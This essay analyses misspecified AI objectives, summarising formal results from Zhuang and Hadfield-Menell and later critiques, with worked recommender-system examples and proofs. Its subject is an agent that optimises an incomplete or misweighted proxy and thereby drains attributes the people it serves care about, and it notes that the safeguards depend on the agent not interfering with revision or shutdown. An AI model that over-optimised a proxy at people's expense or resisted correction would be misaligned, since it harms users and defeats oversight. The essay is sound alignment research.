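# Holding unmentioned attributes at their current levels between revisions of an AI system's objective

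## The problem of omitted attributes and two partial remedies

The people who write an AI agent's objective care about many aspects of the world, but they usually include only the ones that come to mind and that they can measure. A company that runs a video site can count clicks and minutes watched, but it has no comparable number for whether its users are better off. An agent that pursues clicks and minutes will still change the things its objective leaves out, because improving one aspect of the world tends to use up time, money or attention that the others depend on.

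In one remedy, the agent keeps everything the objective leaves out at its current level, and the human revises the objective at regular intervals. An attribute is a measurable aspect of the world that the human cares about. The objective given to the agent is a proxy, which depends on some attributes, called mentioned, and not on the rest, called unmentioned. An unmentioned attribute that the agent keeps at a fixed level is a held attribute, and the period between one revision of the proxy and the next is a round.

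*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) provides the formal core of the subject. The paper came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2020. It starts from King Midas, who starved after wishing that everything he touched would turn to gold, and treats his mistake as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on another's behalf but has different incentives. Economists have long known that contracts between people leave things out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask when leaving things out of an AI agent's objective does harm, and what can prevent it.

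### The model

A state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each attribute. The human's utility $U(s)$ is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of anything is better if nothing else changes. The attributes draw on a shared resource, so they cannot all keep rising at once. The function $C(s)$, also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, measures how much of the resource a state uses, and a state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$. Each attribute $s_i$ also has a minimum value $b_i$.

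The human can change the world only through the agent. The proxy $\tilde U$ may depend on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes, with $J < L$. Given a proxy, the agent moves the state continuously along a path of feasible states, and over time the proxy's value approaches its maximum over feasible states. The human knows nothing else about how the agent behaves, so a guarantee has to hold for every path the agent might take.

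The model needs one more quantity, the sensitivity of an attribute:

$$\text{sensitivity of } i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

The numerator is the utility the human gains from a little more of attribute $i$, and the denominator is the amount of resource this uses. Sensitivity is therefore the utility gained per unit of resource at the current state. If two attributes differ in sensitivity, moving some resource from the less sensitive one to the more sensitive one makes the human better off.

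Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is the plain sum of the four, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100, which stands for users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen:

$$U(s) = s_A + s_B + s_C + s_D, \qquad C(s) = s_A^2 + s_B^2 + s_C^2 + s_D^2 - 100$$

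Ad revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designer's proxy is $s_A + s_B$. The paper describes the starting point only as one with high diversity and well-being. In this illustrative example, every floor is 0 and the system starts at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, in the order A, B, C, D. The squares sum to 100, so the resource is fully used, and $U = 16$. At this point, the sensitivity of each attribute is $1/(2s_i)$, which is 0.5 for ad revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being. The best feasible state is $(5, 5, 5, 5)$, with $U = 20$.

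In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one referee thought the setting too restricted to apply directly to any real reinforcement-learning problem and observed that most of the theorems restate fairly simple intuitions. That seems right, but the model's simplicity also makes it useful for tracing exactly what each assumption contributes.

### Optimising an incomplete proxy to the end

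If the agent's path settles at some state, then by Theorem 1 of the paper every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there. To see why, suppose the path has settled while diversity is still above its floor. The agent could then lower diversity slightly and spend the freed resource on ad revenue. This would raise the proxy's value, since the proxy does not depend on diversity. So the agent had not reached the proxy's best state, and the path had not settled.

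In the running example, an agent that pushes A and B up equally and takes the resource equally from C and D passes through these states:

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy, A + B | Human utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

For a long stretch, optimizing the proxy also raises the human's utility. The agent passes through the state that is best for the human but does not stop there, because the proxy is still increasing. Most of the harm comes at the end, when the last 0.14 gain in proxy value lowers the human's utility by 1.86. By then, another unit of ad revenue takes many resources, while keeping the last unit of diversity would have taken few. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report the same pattern in their plots for every choice of two attributes, with utility rising early, leveling off and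 then dropping quickly.

An omitted attribute can fall to its floor without total utility dropping below its starting level, though. If the proxy had omitted only well-being, the agent would have ended at $(5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0)$, with a utility of 17.32, which is below 20 but above the starting 16.

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss is unbounded. For each utility level $u$, consider the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least $u$ to the human, ignoring the floors. Suppose this set is compact for every $u$, which here means closed and bounded, so that moving far enough in any direction either exhausts the resource or takes utility below $u$. Then for any incomplete proxy and any $u$, however low, full optimisation takes utility down to $u$ or below, provided that the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the set is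 not compact for some $u$, there is a proxy, and a path that optimises it fully, along which utility keeps returning to at least $u$.

The proof of the main direction extends the argument for Theorem 1. A continuous function has a maximum on a compact set, so among the states with utility at least $u$ there is one where the proxy is highest. From that state, the agent can raise the proxy by shifting a small amount of resources from an unmentioned attribute to a mentioned one, if the floor allows it. The new state must have utility below $u$, because its proxy value exceeds the maximum among states with utility at least $u$. An agent that drives the proxy towards its overall maximum therefore has to leave the set of states with utility at least $u$.

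Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give diminishing returns as a sufficient condition for compactness. The condition requires that sensitivities never increase and tend to zero as attributes grow, that raising any attribute has a minimum resource cost, and that $U$ and $C$ are both sums of separate terms, one per attribute. The referee who found the setting restrictive called this last requirement "an incredibly strong assumption".

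*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, examines how much Theorem 2 establishes. Its clearest case has two attributes, with utility $x + y$, resource constraint $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, floors at 0, and a proxy equal to $x$. Full optimisation ends with $y$ at 0 and $x$ near 4.25. This is a loss if the world started at $(3, 3)$, worth 6, but a gain if it started at $(2, 2)$, worth 4. The compactness condition holds in both cases. The gain depends on the floor under $y$. If that floor were $-10$, the same optimisation would end at a utility of about $-5.7$, since $x$ can hardly rise any further while $y$ goes on falling.

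Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower limit. With such a function, every state counts as acceptable for a low enough $u$, and the feasible states stretch downwards without end once one ignores the floors. But proxies can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things get. Neth instead proposes a condition he calls Actual Balance, which requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today and that any feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Together with Theorem 1, this condition implies a loss relative to the start without requiring very low floors.

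The running example has a bounded loss of this kind, from 16 to 14.14. The floors cannot be below 0 in this model, because the sum of squares increases with an attribute only above zero. The example also shows that Neth's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Reducing diversity alone to its floor would still allow a utility of 17.32, above the original 16, and the human is certain to be worse off only once well-being is at its floor too.

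Naming every attribute does not entirely remove the danger. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) builds on this model and proves that a proxy that depends on all the attributes, but trades them off at the wrong rates, can still lead to the state on the efficient frontier that the human likes least. In the example, that state could be $(10, 0, 0, 0)$, worth 10.

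### Holding without revision

If the harm comes from draining the unmentioned attributes, the direct remedy is to forbid it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require every unmentioned attribute to keep its starting level for the whole path, $s_k^{(t)} = s_k^{(0)}$. The human gives the agent one permanent proxy, which is $U$ with the unmentioned attributes fixed at those levels. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility (their Proposition 2), so full optimisation can no longer reduce utility.

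Holding the unmentioned attributes at their current levels may also leave utility unchanged. In the running example, the agent has the proxy $\{A, B\}$ and must hold diversity and well-being at 7 each. Those two use 98 of the 100 units of resource, leaving 2 for ad revenue and engagement quality. The largest sum these can reach with 2 units is 2, at $(1, 1)$, where they already are, so utility stays at 16. The designer has named the two attributes that most need more of the resource, but the agent cannot take any from the other two.

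A better choice of pair would free some of it. But no single proxy of two attributes leads from $(1, 1, 7, 7)$ to $(5, 5, 5, 5)$, because all four attributes have to change and the rule lets only two change. The rule also assumes that the agent knows which attributes to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that the set of things people care about is presumably large and unknown, and they expect that avoiding impact on it will remain hard to implement robustly.

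### Revision without holding

In practice people revise objectives after setting them, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the human step in at fixed intervals of length $\delta$. Each time, the human sees everything that has happened so far and either keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the agent off, which leaves the state where it is. Between interventions, the agent may change unmentioned attributes without restriction.

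The human can now always stop the agent before the disaster of Theorem 2, but can't guarantee any gain from running it. Proposition 3 shows that the plan with the best worst case is to switch the agent off immediately, for a gain of zero. The proof describes an agent that raises a mentioned attribute at a tiny rate $\varepsilon$ and lowers an unmentioned one at the rate $1/\varepsilon$. This agent meets the model's requirements because the proxy is increasing. For any round of positive length, there is an $\varepsilon$ small enough that the human ends it worse off. In the recommender, such an agent might wipe out diversity in exchange for 0.01 of ad revenue, and utility would fall from 16 to 9.01 before the first review.

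That agent wastes most of the resource it takes from diversity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient. A state is efficiently reachable from the current one if it is feasible and no other feasible state does at least as well on the proxy while changing no attribute by more and at least one by less. The supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), explains that an efficient agent does not lower unmentioned attributes for no reason. It may still lower diversity, but only to free resources for an attribute in the proxy.

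With an efficient agent, the choice of proxy starts to matter. Theorem 3 tells the human to name the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivities at the current state, and to use $U$ with the other attributes fixed at their current levels as the proxy. If those $J$ are strictly more sensitive than all the rest, there is a neighbourhood of the current state in which any efficiently reachable state with a higher proxy value also has a higher utility. (For this and the later results, $U$ must be concave and $C$ convex, both with continuous second derivatives, as in the example.)

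The proof tracks how the agent reallocates the resource. Close to the starting state, every mentioned attribute yields more than some rate $\alpha + \delta$ of utility per unit of resource, and every unmentioned attribute yields less than $\alpha - \delta$ (this $\delta$ is a small margin, unrelated to the length of a round). An efficient agent puts everything it takes from unmentioned attributes into mentioned ones, so each unit it moves brings a net gain of at least $2\delta$. This estimate has an error because sensitivities shift as the state moves, but the error shrinks with the square of the distance while the gain shrinks only in proportion to it, so the gain exceeds the error for small enough moves.

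Proposition 4 turns the "small enough" condition into a speed limit, so that the agent does not change the world faster than the human can react. An agent moving at a speed below $\varepsilon$ covers at most $\varepsilon\delta$ in a round of length $\delta$. If the ball of that radius around the current state lies inside the neighbourhood of Theorem 3, the round is certain to help.

On the path in the table, A and B are the two most sensitive attributes at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, so $\{A, B\}$ is the right proxy there by Theorem 3. Suppose the agent moves along this path at one unit of distance per hour in the space of the four attributes. Utility peaks at 20 after about 6.4 hours, falls back to 16 after 12.9, and reaches its minimum of 14.14 after 14.3. A human who reviews the agent every six hours finds a utility of 19.98 at the first review, close to the peak, but 16.98 at the second if they leave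 the agent running. A human who reviews it once a day finds utility already at its minimum. Six hours is safe at the start but far too long near the peak, where the sensitivities are closer together and the neighbourhood is smaller.

A contributor to Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI alignment research, found it interesting that the frequency of revision matters even though the agent could in principle reverse every move. The result also requires that the agent not interfere with the human's ability to change the proxy or switch it off, a condition Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call key, and that the human know which attributes are most sensitive. A referee in the NeurIPS reviews objected to this last requirement, arguing that computing sensitivities takes knowledge of both $U$ and $C$, and that anyone who had $U$ could give it to the agent. The objection is strong but slightly overstated,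 because Theorem 3 requires only the ranking of attributes at the current state and the shape of $U$ along the few it names. Even that is a lot to know about attributes that are unmentioned because nobody can measure them.

Neth considers a version that requires less knowledge from the human, who does not know the sensitivities but can tell whether things are getting better or worse overall. The human lets the agent optimise the best proxy they can devise, stops it when things start getting worse, and looks for a better proxy. This avoids a long decline but does not guarantee reaching the best state, or even any improvement, since utility might fall from the start. The human can also stop the agent at the wrong time if its effects are delayed or if the changes they see have causes unrelated to the agent.

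Even with perfect knowledge and a slow, efficient agent, the guarantee stops applying before the system reaches the best state, because it requires the top $J$ attributes to be strictly more sensitive than the next one. Suppose the recommender is at $(3, 3, 3, 8.54)$, with a utility of 17.54. Well-being has far more of the resource than it needs, and the other three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity. The proxy can name only two, say ad revenue and engagement quality. It doesn't specify where the resource for increasing them should come from, so an efficient agent could take it from well-being, which would raise utility, or from diversity, which would lower it.

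If the human names ad revenue and well-being and the agent holds the other two attributes at their current levels, any extra ad revenue must come out of well-being, whatever path the agent takes. The deadlock at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$ lasts only as long as the proxy is permanent, because a human who can revise it may name a different pair in the next round and so release the resource that the previous round locked up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore combine the two remedies, holding unmentioned attributes and revising the proxy. Each can improve on the starting state under its own assumptions, but neither reaches the best state in general. The combination converges to the best state if the attributes are chosen suitably in each round (their Proposition 5).

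## What one round guarantees

The combined remedy is a series of rounds, so it is only as safe as a single round. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 2 provides the guarantee for a round in which the agent holds every unmentioned attribute at its current level.

Let $\mathcal J$ be the set of mentioned attributes and $\mathcal K$ the set of unmentioned ones, so that a state has two parts, $s = (s_{\mathcal J}, s_{\mathcal K})$. Let $s^{(0)}$ be the state at the start of the round. The human gives the agent the proxy

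$$\tilde U(s_{\mathcal J}) = U\big(s_{\mathcal J},\, s^{(0)}_{\mathcal K}\big),$$

which is $U$ with the held levels filled in. Proposition 2 is that $U(s) = \tilde U(s_{\mathcal J})$ for every state $s$ with $s_{\mathcal K} = s^{(0)}_{\mathcal K}$. The proof is a substitution. If the unmentioned part of $s$ equals its starting value, then $U(s) = U(s_{\mathcal J}, s^{(0)}_{\mathcal K})$, and the right-hand side is the definition of the proxy. Subtracting the same equation at the starting state gives

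$$U(s) - U(s^{(0)}) = \tilde U(s_{\mathcal J}) - \tilde U(s^{(0)}_{\mathcal J}),$$

so any gain in the proxy is a gain of the same size in utility.

Suppose the recommender is at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$ and the designer names ad revenue and well-being. Engagement quality at 1 and diversity at 7 use 50 of the 100 resource units, leaving 50 for the other two. The proxy is $s_A + s_D$ plus a constant 8. With 50 units, it is highest when both attributes are at 5, so the round ends at $(5, 1, 7, 5)$. The proxy rises by 2, and utility rises from 16 to 18.

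The equation compares only two states, so the agent's path between them doesn't matter. Theorem 3 required an efficient agent and small moves because its agent was trading unmentioned attributes for mentioned ones. A holding agent makes no such trades, so it can jump to $(5, 1, 7, 5)$ at once or move there slowly, and it can waste resources. If it left ad revenue and well-being at 3 each and wasted the rest of the resource, utility and the proxy would both fall by 2. An agent that has raised its proxy therefore cannot have done this. In the version of the model with rounds, the proxy has to keep increasing, so the human is no worse off than at the start even if the round stops early.

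Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a concave $U$, a convex $C$ and compactness for all their remedies, but the proof of Proposition 2 uses none of these assumptions and works for any non-empty choice of mentioned attributes. At $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, four of the six pairs the designer could name gain 2 and the other two gain nothing.

The proxy must still account for the held levels when attributes interact. Suppose the value of ad revenue were proportional to engagement quality, with $U = s_A s_B + s_C + s_D$. The right proxy would be $s_A + s_D$ with engagement quality held at 1, and $3s_A + s_D$ with it held at 3. The human therefore has to know how the current levels of the held attributes affect the value of the mentioned ones. When $U$ is a plain sum, the human does not need to know this, because the held levels only add a constant.

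### Floors, and why the agent should not trade a little

An exact level is stricter than necessary if the human knows that more of every unmentioned attribute is better. Suppose the agent only has to keep each of them from falling. Since $U$ rises in every attribute,

$$U(s_{\mathcal J}, s_{\mathcal K}) \ \ge\ U\big(s_{\mathcal J}, s^{(0)}_{\mathcal K}\big) = \tilde U(s_{\mathcal J}),$$

and the gain in utility is at least as large as the gain in the proxy. A floor also lets the agent keep accidental improvements. If a new ranking rule happens to raise diversity to 7.2, exact holding would oblige the agent to push it back down.

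But a floor works only for attributes where the human knows which direction of change is better. In the model, more is always better, but many real attributes aren't like that. Users of the video site may want some notifications but not too many, and a floor could let the number climb without limit. Exact holding does not have this problem, because the proof of Proposition 2 doesn't rely on $U$ being increasing. A designer who knows which direction is better for some attributes can set floors for those and hold the rest.

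Holding unmentioned attributes fixed rules out some trades that look excellent, because the designer may not know what those attributes are worth. Lowering diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13 units of resource, enough to raise ad revenue from 1 to 3.74. If the two count equally, the human gains 1.74. But suppose the designer left diversity out because they could not say what it was worth. Give it an unknown weight $w > 0$, so that $U = s_A + s_B + w s_C + s_D$. The trade then changes utility by $2.74 - w$, which is a loss if $w$ is above 2.74. In general, a move that gains $g$ on the mentioned attributes and lowers diversity by $d$ is a loss whenever $w > g/d$, which is always possible if $w$ has no upper limit. Only moves that do not lower diversity are safe under every weight. With several unmentioned attributes and no known link between their weights, none of them may fall, since the weight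 on the one that fell could be arbitrarily large. If the designer does not know the sign of a weight either, a rise is as dangerous as a fall, and the only safe choice is to hold the attribute exactly at its current level.

Economists arrived at much the same rule from a different problem. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002; first circulated in 1986) builds on Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Bewley's decision-maker has a set of probability distributions and prefers one lottery to another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set. This leaves many pairs of lotteries unranked, so Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that the decision-maker leaves the status quo only for something they prefer to it.

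An expected value is a sum of payoffs weighted by probabilities, and a linear utility is a weighted sum of attribute levels, so the same algebra applies when attribute weights replace probabilities. The floor rule is the extreme case in which every positive weight is admissible. With a narrower set of weights, Bewley's rule permits some trades. A designer who is sure that $w$ lies between 0.5 and 2 can accept the trade above, since it gains at least 0.74.

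The analogy is imperfect because Bewley's case is indecisiveness in beliefs. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) distinguishes this from indecisiveness in tastes, where the probabilities are settled but several utility functions remain possible. Not knowing how much diversity matters is closer to indecisiveness in tastes. Bewley also insists that rationality does not require inertia. Moving to an option that one cannot rank against the status quo would be just as rational, so not knowing the weights is not enough to require holding an attribute at its current level. The reason to hold it here is that the possible loss is unlimited if the weight has no upper limit.

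Inertia has a further advantage when an agent makes several choices. Suppose an agent accepts any trade that is an improvement under at least one admissible weight. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) defines this rule, called justifiable preferences, alongside Bewley's. It notes that the rule ranks every pair of options but violates transitivity, whereas Bewley's is transitive but leaves some pairs unranked. Let $w$ lie anywhere between 1 and 3. The agent gives up 1 unit of diversity for 2 of ad revenue, which is an improvement if $w$ is below 2. Later it gives up 2.1 units of ad revenue for 0.9 of diversity, which is an improvement if $w$ is above 2.33. It now has 0.1 less of each, which is worse under every weight. Bewley's rule blocks both trades. It also makes each accepted option the new status quo, so a series of accepted changes ends in a state that is better than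 the first under every admissible weight.

*Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues, 2020) describes a still more cautious rule, under which a decision-maker leaves the status quo only if the new option's worst case beats the status quo's best case. The rule is meant for people who know the range of results each option can have but cannot work out how both would fare under the same circumstances. In the round that ended at $(5, 1, 7, 5)$, with $w$ between 0.5 and 2, the new state is worth $11 + 7w$, at worst 14.5, and the old one was worth $9 + 7w$, at best 23. The rule rejects the change because it compares the two states at different values of $w$, even though the change gains exactly 2 whatever $w$ is. Holding guarantees this gain because the unknown term, $7w$, is the same before and after and cancels.

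### When the held attributes drift

No real agent will keep an attribute at exactly 7. Let $d_k$ be the drift in held attribute $k$ over the round, and let $M_k$ be the largest marginal value of that attribute, $\partial U / \partial s_k$, anywhere between its reference level and where it ended up. Then

$$U(s) - U(s^{(0)}) \ \ge\ \Big[\tilde U(s_{\mathcal J}) - \tilde U(s^{(0)}_{\mathcal J})\Big] - \sum_{k \in \mathcal K} M_k\, d_k .$$

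This follows from splitting the change into two steps. The first step moves the mentioned attributes to their final levels and holds the others fixed, which by Proposition 2 changes utility by exactly the proxy gain. The second lets the held attributes drift, which lowers utility by at most $M_k$ for each unit of $d_k$.

In the recommender, every marginal value is 1. If the round reaches 5 and 5 but engagement quality falls to 0.7 and diversity to 6.7, the proxy gains 2 and utility gains at least $2 - 0.3 - 0.3 = 1.4$. The bound is exact here because both drifts are downwards. A downward drift of 1 in each would have cancelled the gain. If every round takes the levels it finds as its new reference, small drifts can add up across rounds.

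The bound has to use the largest marginal value, not the one at the start. Suppose the human valued diversity at $\ln s_C$ and it stood at 0.5. Its marginal value would be 2, which suggests a loss of 0.6 from a drift of 0.3. The actual loss is 0.92, because the marginal value of diversity rises as diversity falls. At 0.2 the marginal value is 5, so the bound correctly allows for a loss of up to 1.5.

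To use the bound, a designer needs an upper limit on the worth of each unmentioned attribute and needs to know how far each has moved, though some may be unmeasurable. Exact holding made both unnecessary. A drift is in effect an unintended trade, and without a limit on $w$, no downward drift is safe, however small.

Tolerances have a further problem, because lowering a held attribute frees resource that the agent can use to raise the proxy. Suppose the designer lets each held attribute vary by up to 0.3. An optimising agent will lower each one by the full 0.3. Lowering diversity to 6.7 adds 0.40 to the proxy and reduces utility by 0.3, which is a good trade. Lowering engagement quality to 0.7 adds only 0.05 for the same loss of utility, which is a bad trade, but the agent makes both because the proxy includes the gains and none of the losses. A tolerance should therefore be as small as the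 agent's unavoidable error.

### Wrong weights among the mentioned attributes

Proposition 2 assumes that the proxy is the human's own utility function on the attributes it mentions. Suppose the designer names ad revenue and well-being at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$ but believes ad revenue counts ten times as much as well-being. The proxy is then $10 s_A + s_D$, and with engagement quality and diversity held perfectly, the round ends near $s_A = 7.04$, $s_D = 0.70$. The proxy rises from 17 to 71, while utility falls from 16 to 15.74.

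On the way there, utility peaks for the round at 18, when ad revenue and well-being are both 5, and then falls as the agent continues. If the agent moves at one unit of distance per hour, it reaches the peak after about four and a half hours, and utility drops below 16 after a little over nine. The agent's speed and the timing of reviews therefore still matter, as they did without holding unmentioned attributes fixed.

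If the proxy weighs ad revenue $r$ times as heavily as well-being, the round ends with ad revenue $r$ times as high as well-being. The human is worse off than at the start once $r$ exceeds 7. At exactly 7, the agent ends at $s_A = 7$, $s_D = 1$, which is the starting point with the two levels swapped. This threshold equals the ratio of the two sensitivities at the start, so the first round tolerates more misweighting than later rounds do. If ad revenue and well-being started at 4 and 6, the human would be worse off once $r$ exceeded 1.5.

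Holding does limit the damage, as the following cases from the same starting point show.

| Proxy | Unmentioned attributes | Final state (A, B, C, D) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_A + s_D$ | held | (5, 1, 7, 5) | 18 |
| $10 s_A + s_D$ | held | (7.04, 1, 7, 0.70) | 15.74 |
| $s_A + s_D$ | free | (7.07, 0, 0, 7.07) | 14.14 |
| $10 s_A + s_D$ | free | (9.95, 0, 0, 1.00) | 10.95 |

Neth distinguishes proxies that omit attributes, which he calls subset proxies, from proxies that include every attribute but have a simpler form than the true utility. For example, someone who cares about $\alpha x + \beta y$ but doesn't know the weights might use $x + y$. The model covers subset proxies, and holding repairs only those. In Neth's two-attribute example, the proxy $x$ alone does more harm the lower the floor under $y$ is. The misweighted proxy $10x + y$ settles at about $(4.18, 0.86)$, worth 5.05,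 however low the floor is, which is a limited loss for someone who started at $(3, 3)$.

A proxy can also track something the human does not care about but that tends to go along with something they do. A designer might count clicks as a stand-in for engagement quality. If the agent holds quality at its current level while raising clicks, the human gains nothing. Otherwise, the correlation offers little protection. Neth points out that Theorem 1 requires only that the proxy increase in the features it depends on, so full optimisation of clicks still drives quality to its floor.

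Misweighting in general is the subject of Theorem 6.1 of Cross and colleagues, who took up Neth's point in August 2026. They imagine researchers whose training method guarantees that the agent values every attribute the humans value, always preferring more, but possibly at the wrong rates of exchange. They call the agent's value function $\eta$-catastrophic if human value ends up at $\eta$ or below in expectation as the agent's optimising power grows without limit, for every method of optimising and every initial distribution over states. Suppose the set of feasible attribute levels is bounded. An $\eta$-catastrophic function of this kind then exists if and only if some state on the Pareto frontier is worth $\eta$ or less to the humans. (On the frontier, no attribute can rise without another falling.)

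An agent that always prefers more ends up on the frontier. Conversely, any frontier state is the unique optimum for some agent that always prefers more. No feasible state has more of one attribute and at least as much of the others, so one can draw a surface that touches the feasible set only at that frontier state. Cross and colleagues construct such a surface and an increasing function that is constant along it. Within the feasible set, the function has its only maximum at that state.

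A held round is a bounded problem, so the theorem applies to it. With engagement quality held at 1 and diversity at 7, the frontier is the set of states where $s_A^2 + s_D^2 = 50$. Its worst points have one of the two attributes at 0 and a utility of 15.07, so this is the lowest utility that wrong weights can lead to if the agent finishes the round on the frontier. The proxy $s_A + 0.05 s_D^2$ leads to this worst case because, although it rises in both attributes, it is highest on the frontier where well-being is 0. Without holding, the worst frontier state has a utility of 10.

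Accurate measurement does not help with any of this. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that decides how much to spend on ingredients and has reliable data on meals served and customer satisfaction. Even if its proxy increases with both, the best plan under that proxy can be to sacrifice satisfaction completely.

The theorem shows that bad proxies exist but, as Cross and colleagues make clear, not how often training would produce one. That would take a probability distribution over proxies, and they note that the natural candidate, which favours simple functions, can give almost any answer depending on how one measures simplicity. The result also concerns unlimited optimisation, whereas a round can end sooner. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, such a proxy also cannot bring about the worst state. By a corollary of the theorem, this would require a frontier state with no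 feasible state below it, and the agent in that model can always let any attribute fall to its floor.

Bewley's rule can help here too, since weights are easier to bound than to pin down. Suppose the designer knows only that ad revenue is worth between a third as much as well-being and three times as much. The agent can then move resource from well-being to ad revenue as long as this is an improvement at every ratio in that range, and it stops when well-being is three times as high as ad revenue. In the recommender example, it stops with ad revenue at 2.24 and well-being at 6.71, and utility is 16.94. The gain is less than half of what correct weights would allow, but it is a gain at every ratio in the range. Neth sees some value in a similar technique from machine learning, using a set of proxies and making sure the agent does well on all of them, though he notes that the whole set may still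 miss something that matters.

### Neth's objections to changing the proxy

Neth also criticises the combined remedy directly and lists its strong assumptions. The human must be able in principle to measure every attribute, because any of them may need to enter the proxy at some point. The human must also know the sensitivities, which requires measuring true utility. The agent must keep the unmentioned attributes constant, and compactness must hold.

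Two of these objections mostly don't apply to a single round. Proposition 2 doesn't use compactness, so it also covers the utility functions with a lower limit that compactness excludes. The human also doesn't need sensitivities for the round to be safe. If they choose the pair badly, as with ad revenue and engagement quality at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, nothing happens. Neth measures the harm from a proxy in two ways. Actual proxy loss is the utility at the start minus the utility where optimisation ends. Ideal proxy loss is the best feasible utility minus that same final utility. With correct weights and exact holding, an agent that has not lowered its proxy has an actual loss of zero or less, but the ideal loss can be any size. For the badly chosen pair, the ideal loss is 4.

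The objection about measuring true utility does apply in a weaker form, because the weights among the mentioned attributes have to be roughly right. Mentioning one attribute at a time does not avoid this. At $(1, 1, 7, 7)$ the resource is fully used, so an agent that may change only ad revenue has no way to raise it. Once no resource is idle, any gain has to come from trading one mentioned attribute for another, and the designer needs some idea of the rate.

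Neth's remaining objection, that an agent can hardly hold constant what nobody can measure, is the most serious for a single round, but it applies more to some attributes than to others. An agent can leave a database untouched even if nobody knows what its contents are worth, and people could check a log of its actions to see whether it had. Community well-being is harder to hold constant because every change to the ranking may affect it, and the agent can't protect it by avoiding one part of the system.

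## How repeated rounds reach the best state

With exact holding and correct weights, no round lowers utility, but some rounds gain nothing. To reach the best state, the human has to choose the attributes for each round so that the agent can gain something for as long as a better state exists. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a rule for this choice in Proposition 5. Each round runs as follows:

1. The human finds the attribute with the highest sensitivity and the attribute with the lowest, at the current state.
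2. The human gives the agent a proxy that mentions only these two. The proxy is $U$ with every other attribute fixed at its level at that moment.
3. The agent optimises the proxy and holds the other attributes at those levels.
4. The next round starts from the state the agent has reached.

If several attributes tie, the human may pick any of them. In the recommender, this takes two rounds.

| Round | Start (A, B, C, D) | Sensitivities at the start | Mentioned | End | Utility |
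|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.07, 0.07 | A and D | (5, 1, 7, 5) | 16 to 18 |
| 2 | (5, 1, 7, 5) | 0.1, 0.5, 0.07, 0.1 | B and C | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 18 to 20 |

The agent holds diversity at 7 throughout the first round and takes resource from it in the second. At $(5, 5, 5, 5)$ all four sensitivities are 0.1, so no further round can improve the state.

The proxy has to mention at least two attributes, because once the resource has run out, one attribute can increase only if another decreases. Two are enough however many attributes there are, so a designer who can compare only two attributes at a time can in principle steer a system with a hundred.

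### Why the rounds end there

The supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch*, gives the cleaner version of the proof. By Proposition 2, utility never falls from one round to the next, and by the compactness assumption, it has a maximum over the feasible states. A sequence that never falls and is bounded above converges, so utility converges to some value.

Next, the proof shows that a state with this limiting value must have equal sensitivities and no idle resource. If attribute $i$ had sensitivity $\sigma_i$ and attribute $j$ had a lower sensitivity $\sigma_j$, moving a small amount $\varepsilon$ of resource from $j$ to $i$ would raise utility by about $(\sigma_i - \sigma_j)\varepsilon$. One more round would then push utility above its limit, which is a contradiction. If some resource were idle, the agent could raise both of its attributes, and the same contradiction would follow.

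It remains to show that such a state is the best one. Call it $s^*$, let $\alpha$ be the common sensitivity, and take any other feasible state $s'$. Write $\Delta_i$ for the difference in attribute $i$ between $s'$ and $s^*$, and $u_i$ and $c_i$ for the derivatives of $U$ and $C$ with respect to that attribute at $s^*$. A convex function lies above its tangents, and $C(s^*) = 0$, so

$$0 \ \ge\ C(s') \ \ge\ \sum_i c_i \Delta_i .$$

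A concave function lies below its tangents, and equal sensitivities mean that $u_i = \alpha c_i$ for every attribute. Therefore

$$U(s') - U(s^*) \ \le\ \sum_i u_i \Delta_i \ =\ \alpha \sum_i c_i \Delta_i \ \le\ 0.$$

No feasible state is better than $s^*$. One version of the main paper swaps the derivatives of $U$ and $C$ in these two lines, which makes the argument hard to follow, but the supplement has them right.

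The last step is sound and doesn't depend on the agent. The middle step is the weak point because the proof assumes that the agent will use any available gain, that it is free to lower the less sensitive attribute, and that some pair offers a gain whenever a better state exists. Each of these assumptions can fail.

### Agents that make less and less progress

In the model, the proxy has to rise during a round of fixed length, but the agent has to come close to the proxy's maximum only if it has unlimited time. The human replaces the proxy after a limited time, so the agent may indefinitely raise each new proxy a little less than the one before.

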